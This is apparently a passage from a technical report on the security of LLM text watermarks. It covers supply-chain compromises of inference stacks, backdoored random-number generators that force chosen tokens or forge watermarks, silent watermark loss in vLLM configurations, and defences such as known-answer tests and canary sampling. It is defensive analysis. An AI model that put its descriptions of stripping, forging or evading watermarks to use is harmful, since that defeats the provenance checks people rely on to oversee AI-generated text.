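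The tj-actions attack mostly exposed secrets used during builds. A build runner doesn't normally handle customer requests, so a job would need the watermark key only if the operator built the key into a container image or tested a detector with it. An operator who uses a dummy key for tests and delivers the real one only to running servers avoids this risk. But a build runner may also have credentials for changing production systems, which an attacker could use to reach the key later.

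LiteLLM poses a more direct risk because companies run it in production. But it usually runs separately from the inference server, so the key isn't in its process unless clients send the key with their requests, as *vllm-sbw* allows. If the two programs shared a Python installation, the startup code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 or 1.107.0 would also have run inside the inference server.

If a cloud machine's role has permission to read the watermark key from the secret store, an attacker with that role's stolen credentials may also be able to request the key from their own computer. The store would record the request as coming from an authorized machine.

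### Pinning versions and waiting

An operator can pin packages by recording a checksum of every approved file in a lock file. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. A version number alone gives weaker protection because it doesn't identify the file's contents. The tj-actions attackers exploited this by moving version labels to malicious code, while a project pinned to the hash of a particular code revision would have kept the old code. Labels on container images can also be moved. In October, LiteLLM's `latest` and `main-stable` labels pointed to infected images for a time.

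Pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, but PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. However, a checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, so an operator who updates the lock file during an attack pins the malicious version. Lock files also tend to leave out tools that aren't part of the finished program, such as Trivy and any scanner or monitoring program that the operator installs separately on the server. They don't include vLLM's cache files either.

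Waiting before adopting new releases reduces the risk of approving a bad one. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives the example of three days. A three-day wait would have blocked both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. It might not have stopped the impostor `torchtriton` package. If that was uploaded on 25 December, pip would have started accepting it on the 28th, two days before PyTorch learned of it. A cooldown for Python packages doesn't cover container images or GitHub actions.

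Waiting also delays security fixes. An operator who waited three days to install the Ollama fix would have left the server's memory exposed for three more days. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner for known flaws, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates. If nearly everyone waited, a bad release might also go unnoticed for longer, because fewer users would install it early and report it. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM in March. Researchers who scan new uploads don't depend on such reports, but they could miss code designed to stay inactive for a week.

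### Signatures and independent rebuilds

A digital signature on a package shows that someone with the publisher's signing key approved it. Provenance is a signed record of how the package was made, such as which code repository and build process produced it. PyPI supports these records for projects that use Trusted Publishers, a system that gives the build process a short-lived token for each release. A stolen token soon stops working, and a release uploaded another way lacks the usual record.

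Such a check could have exposed the March attack if LiteLLM had already used the system, because the attackers bypassed the official build process and uploaded their packages directly. LiteLLM later adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images.

Neither measure stopped the October attack. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine. By mid-November, the company had replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build process. This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, but an attacker who controls the build process can still get a valid signature.

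A reproducible build can catch some attacks that signatures miss. If a project's build process always turns the same source code into exactly the same package, other people can rebuild the package and compare the result with the published one. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, treats the March attack as a mismatch between public source code and the published package. After that attack, LiteLLM checked the contents of its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 against the matching source code and found no malicious code in them.

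A rebuild should also have exposed the October release, because the attacker built it from a different repository. But someone has to compare the rebuild with the release before operators install the package, and LiteLLM made its March comparison only after the attack. The method also fails if the malicious code is in the public source, because the rebuild would then match the release. The October attacker had enough control over LiteLLM's repositories to put it there. Packages with compiled parts, such as GPU programs, are harder to rebuild exactly, because the result can depend on the compiler and the machine.

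### Limiting outbound connections

Once an inference server has its model, it needs to contact few outside systems, so an operator can block connections to all others. This would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen data directly to the attackers' lookalike address. Monitoring connections can also reveal an attack, which is how StepSecurity discovered the one on tj-actions. A gateway such as LiteLLM is harder to restrict because it has to reach many outside providers.

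The earlier attacks show two ways around such limits. The `torchtriton` code sent its data through DNS, which many firewalls allow because programs need it to find other machines. An operator can close this route by letting servers use only an internal DNS service that resolves only approved names. The tj-actions code wrote secrets to the job's log, which GitHub published, so it didn't have to send them to the attackers. On an inference server, malicious code could likewise write the watermark key to a log that is copied off the machine, or hide it in the model's answers, where a few hundred bytes would be hard to notice.

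## What happens if the random-number code is altered?

Malicious code inside an inference server can do harm by changing how the server produces random numbers, without stealing the watermark key. Depending on which numbers the code changes, an attacker can learn the green lists, break the watermark, or promote chosen words while the watermark stays valid. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a production watermark. The evidence comes from laboratory work on language models, an experiment on image classifiers, and a backdoor in network equipment.

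### Green lists and token draws

A green-list server needs random-looking numbers for two jobs at every token. The keyed generator is the PRNG that turns the key and the preceding tokens into the green list. After the watermark raises the green tokens' scores, the sampler uses a separate random number to pick one token. A common method is to lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the token whose segment contains the number. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, any number from 0.5 up to but not including 0.8 gives B. The detector must reproduce the keyed generator's output exactly, but it never needs the sampler's numbers.

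An attacker who alters the keyed generator only on the server destroys the watermark, because the detector rebuilds different green lists and computes a z-score near zero. The attacker gains more if the operator builds the server and the detector from the same compromised package. The altered code can then ignore the provider's key and use the attacker's number in both programs. Detection works as before, but the attacker knows every green list and can forge the watermark without seeing the provider's key. Replacing the key doesn't help, because the code ignores the new one too.

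An operator can check for this fault by running the detector with a made-up key, which should find no watermark. A subtler change would pass that check. For example, if the code used only 16 bits of the real key, the attacker could try all 65,536 possible values on one marked passage.

Altering the sampler doesn't change the green lists, but it lets the attacker influence the wording. To make a particular word more likely, the attacker's code has to both read the token probabilities and control the random number, because each token's stretch of the line moves at every step. A rigged source without access to the probabilities has cruder effects. For example, if its numbers are too often close to 0, the sampler favors whichever tokens come first on the line.

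In some schemes the keyed generator also does the sampler's job. Gumbel sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed for OpenAI, uses the key and the context to give each token v a number rᵥ between 0 and 1. The server then picks the token with the highest value of

rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and a number of 0.6, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a number of 0.9. Their values are about 0.57 and 0.35, so the likelier token wins despite its smaller number. If the numbers are random, each token wins with exactly its own probability, so the server needs no further draw. An attacker who controls these numbers controls both the watermark and the text.

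SynthID-Text falls between Gumbel sampling and the green list in how much the sampler's random draw affects the choice of token. Its keyed values change the token probabilities, and the sampler then draws from the result. Two layers can shift a pair of equally likely tokens to about 94:6, and each further layer, on average, leaves less randomness in the draw.

### Dual EC and the Juniper routers

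The best-known backdoor in a random-number generator involves Dual EC, a PRNG designed by the US National Security Agency. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Let x() stand for a point's first coordinate. From its secret state s, the generator computes

output = x(sQ), next state = x(sP)

Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the point behind an output by d to get sP, which gives the next state and all later outputs. The generator leaves out 2 of the 32 bytes of each coordinate, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities. As far as is publicly known, people without d can't do this.

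Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed how an intruder exploited this design. Juniper Networks had added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen VPN routers in 2008, using its own Q. In 2012, someone changed Q in Juniper's source code, along with the expected result of the generator's self-test. Whoever knew d for the new Q could then decrypt customers' VPN traffic. Juniper disclosed the change only in December 2015.

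Testing the routers' output would not have revealed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before. Juniper had also meant to pass Dual EC's output through another generator, which would have blocked the attack. Because of a programming mistake, this step never ran, and the laboratory that certified the product didn't notice. The US standards agency, NIST, had already advised against Dual EC in September 2013. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of its revised guidance, and the final version, announced in NIST (2015), also omits it.

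Green lists made with an attacker's key would look just as random, so statistical tests on them would find nothing either. Unlike Juniper's customers, though, the operator can check the server's output with a separately written detector that uses the real key. If the server is using the attacker's key, the detector will find no watermark, which shows that something is wrong.

### One bit in 64

A much simpler change than the Dual EC backdoor can also do damage. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked randomized smoothing, a method that calculates how far someone could alter an image without changing a classifier's answer. It does this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and classifying each copy.

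The researchers altered the PRNG in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. The most effective version changed one bit in some of the 64-bit numbers, the bit that makes the noise positive or negative. On 500 test images, the setting that was easiest to detect, which made all the noise positive, overstated the safe distance by up to 81 times. The setting that was hardest to detect overstated the distance by up to 18 times, and more than doubled it for 5% of images.

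NIST publishes a set of statistical tests for random numbers. Three of them detected the stealthy setting, but reliably only in samples of more than about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits, so an operator who tested short samples would have missed the attack.

### Random numbers in machine-learning frameworks

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries produce random numbers, and found little consistency and some insecure defaults. Keras, a library for building neural networks, uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. Part of TensorFlow Privacy, a library that adds noise to protect training data, takes its seed from the clock. At microsecond precision, an attacker who knows the time to within ten seconds has to try only about 10 million seeds.

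PyTorch uses a PRNG called the Mersenne Twister on the CPU and another called Philox on the GPU, so the same seed produces different numbers on the two devices. If a watermark relies on these generators and the server makes its green lists on a GPU, a detector running on a CPU will rebuild the wrong lists. Watermarked text then appears unmarked even without an attack. Operators can avoid this by running both programs on the same kind of device, or by using watermark code that includes its own generator.

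Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a tool that finds the functions in a framework that use random numbers and replaces unsafe ones while a program runs. In static mode, it supplies a securely seeded generator wherever the program hasn't specified one, and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. Dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on batches of 100 numbers.

| Task in PyTorch | Without RNGGuard | Static mode | Dynamic mode |
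|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 1,000 uniform random numbers | 0.015 ms | 0.022 ms | 1.266 ms |
| One pass through the training data, image model | 15 s | 22 s | 132 s |

In these measurements, static mode slowed individual random functions by 28% to 112%. A pass of training with privacy noise took 55 seconds without the tool and 571 seconds when the tool tested every batch. Testing only every tenth sequence and letting training continue during the tests cut this to 108 seconds.

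They didn't measure how much time the dynamic check adds to text generation. If it took the same time there, it would add about 1.25 milliseconds per token, or 8% of the 15.6 milliseconds that Gemma 7B needed in Google DeepMind's test. The check also warns when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so about one in 100 good batches would cause a false alarm. A server that generates millions of tokens would produce many of these.

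RNGGuard could also interfere with a watermark. If the watermarking code passes its own seeded generator to each function, the tool will probably leave that generator unchanged. If the code instead seeds PyTorch's shared generator and then shuffles the vocabulary, the tool could substitute a different generator, and the detector would no longer find the watermark.

### Forcing chosen tokens

In May 2026, researchers at Fujian University of Technology in China and their partners published two papers on an attack they call SeedHijack. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has replaced the server's random-number module, for instance through a compromised package. The malicious module reads the final token probabilities, finds the stretch of the line that belongs to the target token and returns its midpoint.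 To force token B in the earlier example, it would return 0.65. The model's weights and probabilities stay the same, so checks on them don't detect the attack.

On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the attack produced the exact intended sequence of tokens in 538 of 540 attempts. The two failures involved target tokens with probabilities below one in 10 million, too small for the number format to represent reliably. The attack also succeeded in all 720 attempts on four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Safety training made no difference because it changes the probabilities but not how the server uses them to draw tokens.

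These success rates are unsurprising, since a number on B's stretch always selects B. However, the researchers targeted only tokens to which the model gave a meaningful probability. Settings such as top-p reduce the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, and no random number can then select them. The attacker can therefore steer the model only among plausible continuations.

You et al. also warn that 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister are enough to predict all later ones. This is of limited use to an outsider, because generated text shows only the range each number fell in, and PyTorch uses a different generator, Philox, on GPUs. In the experiments, the attack code was already running inside the server's process, so it didn't need to predict anything.

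### Steering a watermarked model

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* applies the idea to watermarked text. The attacker tries to make the model use target words, such as brand names, more often, without changing the model or the watermarking code and without editing the finished text. In aware mode, the attacker knows the watermark key and promotes target words only when they are green. In blind mode, the attacker knows nothing about the watermark and promotes them regardless of color.

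At each step, the attack activates with a set probability, 30% in the milder setting. When it is active and any target words are plausible, the code multiplies their probabilities by 10 and rescales all probabilities to add up to one. Target words with a combined probability of 5% would rise to about 34%. The sampler then draws a token as usual.

The attack's algorithm rewrites the probability table, although the paper describes it as an attack on the random-number source alone. A module that only supplied bad numbers couldn't change the table. To produce the same effect, it would need to see the probabilities, as in the token-forcing attack, and choose its numbers to match. In either case, the attacker needs code in the sampling step. Aware mode also requires the key, so the key must already have leaked.

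The researchers tested three models and three watermarks with γ = 0.5, generating 2,000 tokens for each of three prompts about finance. The watermarks were the green list, Unigram, which keeps the same green list for the whole text, and DipMark, which is designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Without the attack, Qwen2-7B with the green list had a z-score of 22.99, and target words made up 22.1% of its text.

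| Watermark and model | z, blind | z, aware | Target words, blind | Target words, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, Qwen2-7B | 26.29 | 55.61 | 58.7% | 61.5% |
| Green list, Llama-3-8B (medical version) | 40.37 | 42.42 | 65.7% | 44.0% |
| Green list, BioMistral-7B | 51.65 | 70.02 | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| Unigram, Qwen2-7B | 66.12 | 71.69 | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| DipMark, Qwen2-7B | 23.26 | 40.16 | 59.5% | 53.3% |

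The main result is the rise from 22.99 to 55.61, a factor of 2.42. The researchers also ran six statistical tests on the text, covering features such as perplexity, repetition and the ranks of the chosen tokens. None flagged the text in either mode, whereas paraphrasing triggered two tests and editing individual tokens triggered five.

The six tests omit an obvious check, which is how often each word appears. In the Qwen2 test, the share of target words nearly tripled, and an operator who compared word frequencies across servers would probably notice. The margins were also smaller than the researchers report. They put the highest reading at about 56% of its alarm level, but repetition reached 0.254, which is 85% of its alarm level of 0.30.

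### Checking the figures

Several of the paper's figures can't all be right. When γ = 0.5, the z-score depends only on the share of green tokens, f, and the number of tokens, T:

z = (2f − 1)√T

A text of 2,000 tokens can have a z of at most √2000, or about 44.7, even if every token is green. A score of 55.61 is possible only if the researchers counted the texts from all three prompts together, which raises the limit to √6000, or about 77.5. The highest score in the paper, 77.03, is just below that limit. But the paper describes the scores in its main results as means.

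The reported shares of green tokens don't match the scores either:

| Test | Reported green share | Reported z | z for 2,000 tokens | z for 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware attack | 78.9% | 55.61 | 25.8 | 44.8 |
| Aware attack with hardware random numbers | 46.0% | 21.65 | −3.6 | −6.2 |

The hardware result is impossible for a text of any length, because the z-score can't be positive when the share of green tokens is below chance. Unmarked text normally has about 50% green tokens, and a working watermark should produce a clearly higher share, yet the researchers treat 46% as a return to normal.

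The size of the increase is also hard to explain with the stated settings. If the unattacked score of 22.99 covers 6,000 tokens, 64.8% of them were green. An attack active at 30% of steps could at best make every token at those steps green, which would raise the total share to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.648, or about 75%, and the z-score to about 39. Steering could also lead the model into text with more open choices, where the watermark is stronger, but the gap between 39 and the reported score is large.

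More likely, the researchers used stronger settings for the headline result. The table of main results lists the mild settings, but a note elsewhere in the paper refers to that table for results with "aggressive" parameters. With the attack active at 70% of steps, the same calculation gives a maximum z of 61. The paper reports the six test results only for the mild settings, so it doesn't show that an attack can raise the z-score 2.42-fold and also pass all six.

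The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for how well the watermark survives the attack, measured as the attacked z-score divided by the unattacked one. The text gives 1.169 for aware mode and 0.125 for blind mode, while a table gives 2.419 and 1.143. In blind mode, a ratio of 0.125 would leave a z-score of about 3, too low for a detector with a threshold of 4, while 1.143 would mean a slightly stronger watermark.

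For the other models and watermarks, the paper divides every attacked score by 22.99, the score from Qwen2 with the green list. A high score for BioMistral may only mean that the watermark is stronger in that model's text. Without an unattacked score for each combination, the ratios don't show that the attack amplified the scores.

### A valid watermark on steered text

The basic mechanism works even if the reported figures are wrong. Suppose each step offers two equally likely words, one of them a target, and γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The table shows what the mild attack would do to a 2,000-token text.

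| | Target word chosen | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 69.0% | 17.0 |
| Blind attack | 60% | 66.4% | 14.7 |
| Aware attack | 54% | 69.8% | 17.7 |

In this example, the blind attack slightly weakens the watermark because it sometimes promotes a red target word over a green alternative. The aware attack strengthens it only slightly. Both scores are far above the usual threshold of 4, so a detector would still identify either text as watermarked.

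The token-forcing attack could also leave a valid watermark if used sparingly. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the key dictates a 20-token sentence in the same 2,000-token answer. About half of those tokens will be green by chance, and z will fall only from 17.0 to 16.9. If the attacker dictated the whole answer, z would be near zero.

A valid watermark is evidence that the text came from the provider's server, or from someone else with the key, but it doesn't show that the server followed the model's own probabilities when sampling. The detector counts green tokens without access to those probabilities, so it can't distinguish a word the model favored from one the attacker promoted.

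Someone with this much access could influence the text more simply, for example by adding a hidden instruction to each prompt to recommend a certain brand. The model would then produce the recommendation itself, and the server would watermark the text as usual. Altering the sampler is harder, but it leaves no trace in a record of prompts.

### Hardware random numbers as a defense

Both SeedHijack papers recommend replacing the software PRNG with a quantum random-number generator, a device that produces numbers by measuring an unpredictable physical process. You and colleagues used a plug-in card that measures quantum fluctuations in light. In a test of 100 attempts, token forcing succeeded every time with the software generator and never with the card. The median time per token rose by 0.6%, to 12.65 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile (the time within which 95% of tokens were generated)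 rose by 59%, to 21.3 milliseconds.

The test shows that the attack fails if the attacker no longer controls the numbers, but not that a hardware device takes away that control. The researchers reject cryptographically secure software generators as a defense because an attacker who has replaced the module can return any number they like. The same objection applies to their own system, which generated 50 million numbers in advance and stored them on disk in a 400-megabyte file. Ordinary software reads that file and passes the numbers to the sampler, so an attacker who replaces that software can ignore the file and return 0.65 as before.

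Hardware random numbers are an even weaker defense against the attack in *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, because the altered code can keep multiplying the probabilities wherever the final random number comes from. In the paper's results, target words still made up 37.0% of the text with hardware numbers, compared with 22.1% without any manipulation. The researchers attribute this to the natural frequency of financial terms, but one would expect the same result if the attack was still partly working.

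The green list depends on the key and the preceding tokens, not on the sampler's random numbers, so anyone with the key and those tokens can compute it. Hardware randomness therefore doesn't stop an aware attacker who has them from matching target words to the green list, although the researchers also argue that it does.

The paper also recommends connecting the watermark's seeding to the quantum device, at a hardware cost of under $2,000 per server. If the operator took the green-list seeds from the device, the detector couldn't reproduce them, so the watermark would be useless. Gumbel sampling has the same problem, because its keyed numbers also choose the tokens. Hardware randomness is more useful for creating the watermark key, which has to be unpredictable but needs to be generated only once. The operating system's secure generator, which collects noise from physical sources, can also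 create the key.

For the sampler, a software PRNG has an advantage over a hardware generator. Dahiya and colleagues point out that hardware generators make it difficult to repeat a randomized program and check that it behaved correctly. If an operator records the software PRNG's seed and keeps it secret, they can regenerate some answers on a clean machine and compare the tokens. A steered answer would differ, although small numerical differences between machines can also occasionally change a token. With a hardware generator, the operator would have to store every number the sampler used, which takes 16 kilobytes for a 2,000-token answer at eight bytes per number and one number per token.

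## How can text leave the server without a sound watermark, and who would notice?

A server can produce text without a usable watermark even if the key stays secret and nobody has changed the random-number code. For example, the cause can be an old settings file or an option that speeds up the server. Apart from Anthropic's warning about six older Claude models, providers have published little about losing watermarks. Most of the evidence here comes from vLLM's source code and documentation, which cover logits processors in general, so applying it to watermarks is an inference.

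### Settings and second routes

A large provider runs many replicas, which are copies of the server that share the traffic for one model. If one of 20 replicas starts with a settings file from before the provider introduced the watermark, about 5% of answers will be unmarked. A second program that calls the same model, such as an overnight job that summarizes documents, can also produce unmarked text. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, this happens if the program doesn't pass the watermark configuration.

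vLLM's current guide, *Custom Logits Processors*, advises developers to make a processor easy to turn off for individual requests, unless it is meant to act on all of them. A watermark should be one of the exceptions. A processor can also check a request's arguments on arrival and reject the request if they are invalid, so an operator could use this check to block any request that tries to change the watermark settings.

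One request's settings can also carry over to a later request. vLLM assigns each active request a numbered slot and reuses the slot later, but it doesn't tell the processor when a request ends, so the processor has to overwrite the old values itself. If an engineer's test request turned the watermark off and the code failed to reset the slot, the next customer whose request used that slot would get unmarked text.

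The routes that vLLM's API key doesn't protect, such as `/invocations`, are a risk only in some setups. The watermark processor runs in the engine, behind all the web routes, so if it acts on every request, it also marks answers sent through these routes. But some operators may have a gateway add the argument that turns the watermark on. A request that bypasses the gateway then lacks the argument, and its answer is unmarked.

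vLLM doesn't check whether a plugin's route duplicates an existing one, so an endpoint plugin that the operator has allowed could take over a main route, such as the normal chat address. It could then forward requests to an unmarked model or add an argument that turns the watermark off. Customers would notice nothing because the address would stay the same. vLLM's developers suggest inspecting the full list of routes after startup.

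### Processors that don't run or get the wrong tokens

vLLM can also leave out a processor that the operator has installed correctly. In a September 2026 copy of vLLM's source code, the function that loads custom processors returns an empty list on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and raises no error. An operator who moved a replica from GPUs to TPUs with the same start command would lose the watermark there.

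Faster software can have the same effect. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a rewrite of the code that runs the model, which operators could turn on with one environment variable. The new code raised output by 56% in a test with a very small model, but as of version 0.18.0 it didn't support logits processors. By November 2026, the guide to custom processors was based on the new code, and vLLM now rejects processors written for the old interface and gives a clear error.

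A processor can also run on the wrong input. YingxuH (2026), in *[Bugfix] Include entry-point logits processor plugins in output token…*, reported that vLLM sometimes gave processors the placeholder −1 instead of the tokens generated so far. The bug affected processors installed as packages, but not those named in the start command, and only when settings such as the repetition penalty were neutral. The proposed fix was still waiting for approval in April 2026.

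The bug report doesn't mention watermarks, but a green-list processor that hashes the preceding tokens would have hashed the same placeholders at every step and used one fixed green list for the whole text. The detector would have rebuilt the lists from the real tokens and found no watermark. A fixed list is also easier for an attacker to learn from samples. An engineer who tested the server with a repetition penalty would have seen a normal z-score.

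Some gaps in the watermark are harmless. When NVIDIA's Dynamo divides the work of answering a request among several machines, it applies processors only on the machines that generate text token by token. A different machine reads the prompt and produces the first token, so that token is unmarked. One unmarked token in 200 hardly changes the z-score.

### Greedy decoding and predictable text

In greedy decoding, which developers often want for repeatable answers, the server always picks the most likely token. If the server discards every other token before SynthID-Text's tournament, the remaining token already has probability 1 and the tournament can't change the choice. The green list can still work, because adding δ = 2 lets a green token beat a red one that is up to 7.4 times as likely.

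Developers can also turn a watermark off by declaring its behavior incorrectly. In vLLM's older interface, developers declared whether a processor could ever change the most likely token. If they declared that it couldn't, vLLM skipped the processor whenever every request in the batch used greedy decoding. A developer might make this declaration by mistake for a watermark that leaves probabilities unchanged on average, even though such a watermark can change the most likely token at a single step.

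Even with normal sampling, predictable text leaves little room for a watermark. An unbiased watermark leaves the token probabilities unchanged on average. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average strength per token of such a watermark can't exceed H, the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Secret scanners apply the same measure to characters, but here it uses natural logarithms. Even the best possible test needs roughly ln(1/α)/H tokens to bring the chance of a false match down to α. The table applies this to α = one in a million.

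| Probabilities of the two possible tokens | Entropy per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 20 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 43 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.056 | 247 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.008 | about 1,750 |

Real detectors need more text because they don't know the model's probabilities. Hugging Face warns that SynthID Text is less effective on factual answers. A low score on a list of dates or standard code may therefore mean only that there were few likely words to choose from.

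### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a large model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability Q and the large model gives it probability P, the server accepts the token with probability min(1, P/Q). For example, if Q is 50% and P is 40%, it accepts the token 80% of the time. After a rejection, the server draws a replacement from the tokens that are more likely under the large model than under the draft model. The resulting tokens follow the large model's probabilities exactly.

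Older releases of vLLM couldn't combine speculative decoding with custom logits processors. If the operator named a processor in the start command, vLLM stopped with an error. If the processor was installed as a package, vLLM started without it, and the only warning in the log concerned three unrelated settings. An operator who turned on speculative decoding to save money could therefore have lost the watermark without knowing it.

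The current interface supports the combination, but the processor gets one row of scores for each draft token and must apply the green list for that row's own context. Suppose a badly adapted processor uses the right context only for the first row, and each pass produces three tokens on average. A 200-token passage that should have 90 green tokens would have about 63, and its z-score would fall from 6.5 to 2.2.

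A developer who hasn't adapted a processor to speculative decoding can have it raise an error at startup if speculative decoding is on. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* includes an example that does this, a processor that discourages repetition. This is a good model for watermarks, because operators notice a failed startup much sooner than a missing watermark.

Watermarking code can slow the server even when it is correct. Suppose the large model and the draft model each assign a 50% probability to the same two tokens. Without a watermark, the server accepts every draft token. If one SynthID-Text layer changes the large model's probabilities to 75% and 25% while the draft model's stay the same, the server accepts only 75% of draft tokens. Engineers may then be tempted to turn the watermark off.

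Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, proved that no method within their framework can guarantee both full speed and a full watermark for every pair of draft and target models if the vocabulary has more than two tokens. They offer two compromises. The server can watermark both models and compare the marked probabilities, which keeps the full watermark but causes more rejections. Or it can watermark the draft but accept or reject tokens using the unmarked probabilities, which keeps the speed but weakens the watermark.

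He et al. avoid this result by using a different measure of watermark strength. Hu and Huang count a watermark as preserved only if every token follows one prescribed set of marked probabilities, while He et al. measure how strongly the tokens depend on the keyed numbers. They also use keyed numbers to decide whether to accept each draft token. They prove that this gives the strongest possible unbiased watermark at full speed, and in their experiments it improved detection without reducing speed. An operator would need to change the server's acceptance step to use the method, because a logits processor only changes scores.

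Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal that a watermark has been lost this way. vLLM's developers aim to make speculative decoding lossless, meaning it doesn't change the output probabilities. An unbiased watermark doesn't change them on average either, so marked and unmarked answers should score about the same.

### A replaced key

A server can also mark text with the wrong key. This can happen by accident if a replica misses a key change or if the dummy key from a leak test ends up in production. An attacker who can edit the server's settings could also install their own key. In each case, a detector that has only the provider's current key will not detect the watermark.

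If both the server and the detector read the key from the secret store, an attacker who replaces it there achieves the same effect as planting altered code in both programs. The detector still recognizes new text as watermarked, but it also accepts the attacker's forgeries. The provider might not notice until the detector stops recognizing older texts.

### Telling accident from sabotage

A missing watermark doesn't show whether anyone removed it on purpose. An engineer who turns on speculative decoding to cut costs would leave the same settings and unmarked answers as an insider who does it to keep a spam campaign from being detected. Records of who made and approved a change can help, but a careful saboteur would choose a change with a plausible purpose. An operator should therefore restore the watermark first, then investigate every unexplained loss as a possible attack.

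Outsiders are unlikely to notice a missing watermark, because they can tell it is missing only if they know the model wrote the text. A regulator with access to the provider's detection service could check by requesting long answers through an ordinary account and submitting them to the detector. Otherwise, the provider has to find the fault itself.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives the watermark code a fixed set of contexts and compares the resulting green lists with stored values. The operator computes the stored values when creating the key, preferably with separately written code. The test can run at startup and every few minutes afterward.

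With γ = 0.25, the lists from two unrelated keys disagree on 37.5% of the vocabulary, so one context is enough to expose a wrong key. Testing more contexts helps catch code that fails only sometimes. If the code gives the wrong list for 1% of contexts, a test with 300 random contexts has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

The program that compares the lists needs only the stored lists or their hashes, not the key. Neither reveals the lists for other contexts if the key is long and random. But an intruder must not be able to edit the stored values. Whoever altered Juniper's routers also changed the expected result of the self-test, so the test still passed.

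This kind of test can miss faults elsewhere in the server. The code may produce correct lists in the test even though vLLM never loads it for real requests or gives it placeholders instead of tokens. A better test sends a request through the whole server. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* explains that Transformers can return the scores from before and after processing. If no other processor is active, a green-list watermark should raise the score of each green token by exactly δ and leave the others unchanged. The operator should keep this option away from customers, who could use it to read the green lists directly.

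### Canary sampling

Canary sampling runs the detector on a sample of live answers from each replica. This tests the text that customers receive, so it can reveal a missing watermark whatever the cause. The detector will miss some properly marked answers because they are short or predictable, so the operator has to look for a drop below the usual detection rate.

Suppose the detector normally recognizes 95% of answers, and then 5% of traffic loses its watermark. The rate falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The number of samples needed to establish such a drop is roughly

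n = [(3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ is the rate after the loss. The 3 sets the alarm at three standard deviations below normal, which gives about one false alarm in 740 tests. The 1.28 gives a 90% chance of noticing the loss.

| Traffic without a watermark | Detection rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | about 10,000 |
| 5% | 90.3% | about 470 |
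| 10% | 85.5% | about 135 |
| 20% | 76.0% | about 40 |

If one replica accounts for all the missing watermarks, testing each replica separately takes far fewer samples. Suppose there are 20 replicas and the operator checks four answers from each, 80 in total. A replica that isn't watermarking will almost certainly fail all four checks. Each check has a 5% chance of missing a watermark that is present, so a healthy replica will fail all four by chance only once in 160,000 rounds. Across all 20 replicas, this gives one false alarm in about 8,000 rounds. The four answers should come from different customers, since one customer's batch of very short answers could fail every check even on a healthy replica.

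Sorting by replica doesn't help if the loss is spread evenly across replicas, as it would be if one type of request turned the watermark off. The operator should also compare models, routes and sampling settings. The overall detection rate can change even when nothing is broken, for example if customers start asking for more code, so it helps to compare answers of similar length and type. Choosing long answers also helps, because the detector recognizes more of them. If it recognized only 60% of the sampled answers, the operator would need about 4,900 samples instead of 470 to notice the same 5% loss.

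The two kinds of test complement each other. The known-answer column in the table refers to a test of the watermark code alone.

| Fault | Possible accident | Possible sabotage | Known-answer test | Canary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark off on one replica | Old settings file | Administrator edits the file | Misses it | Finds it |
| Wrong context tokens | Placeholder bug | Altered server code | Misses it | Finds it |
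| Route leads to an unmarked model | Backup model without the processor | Plugin takes over the route | Misses it | Finds it if the sample includes that route |
| Wrong key on the server only | Dummy key in production | Attacker installs their own key | Finds it | Finds it |
| Wrong key on server and detector | Faulty key change | Attacker edits the secret store | Finds it if the stored values are intact | Misses it |

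### What a saboteur can still hide

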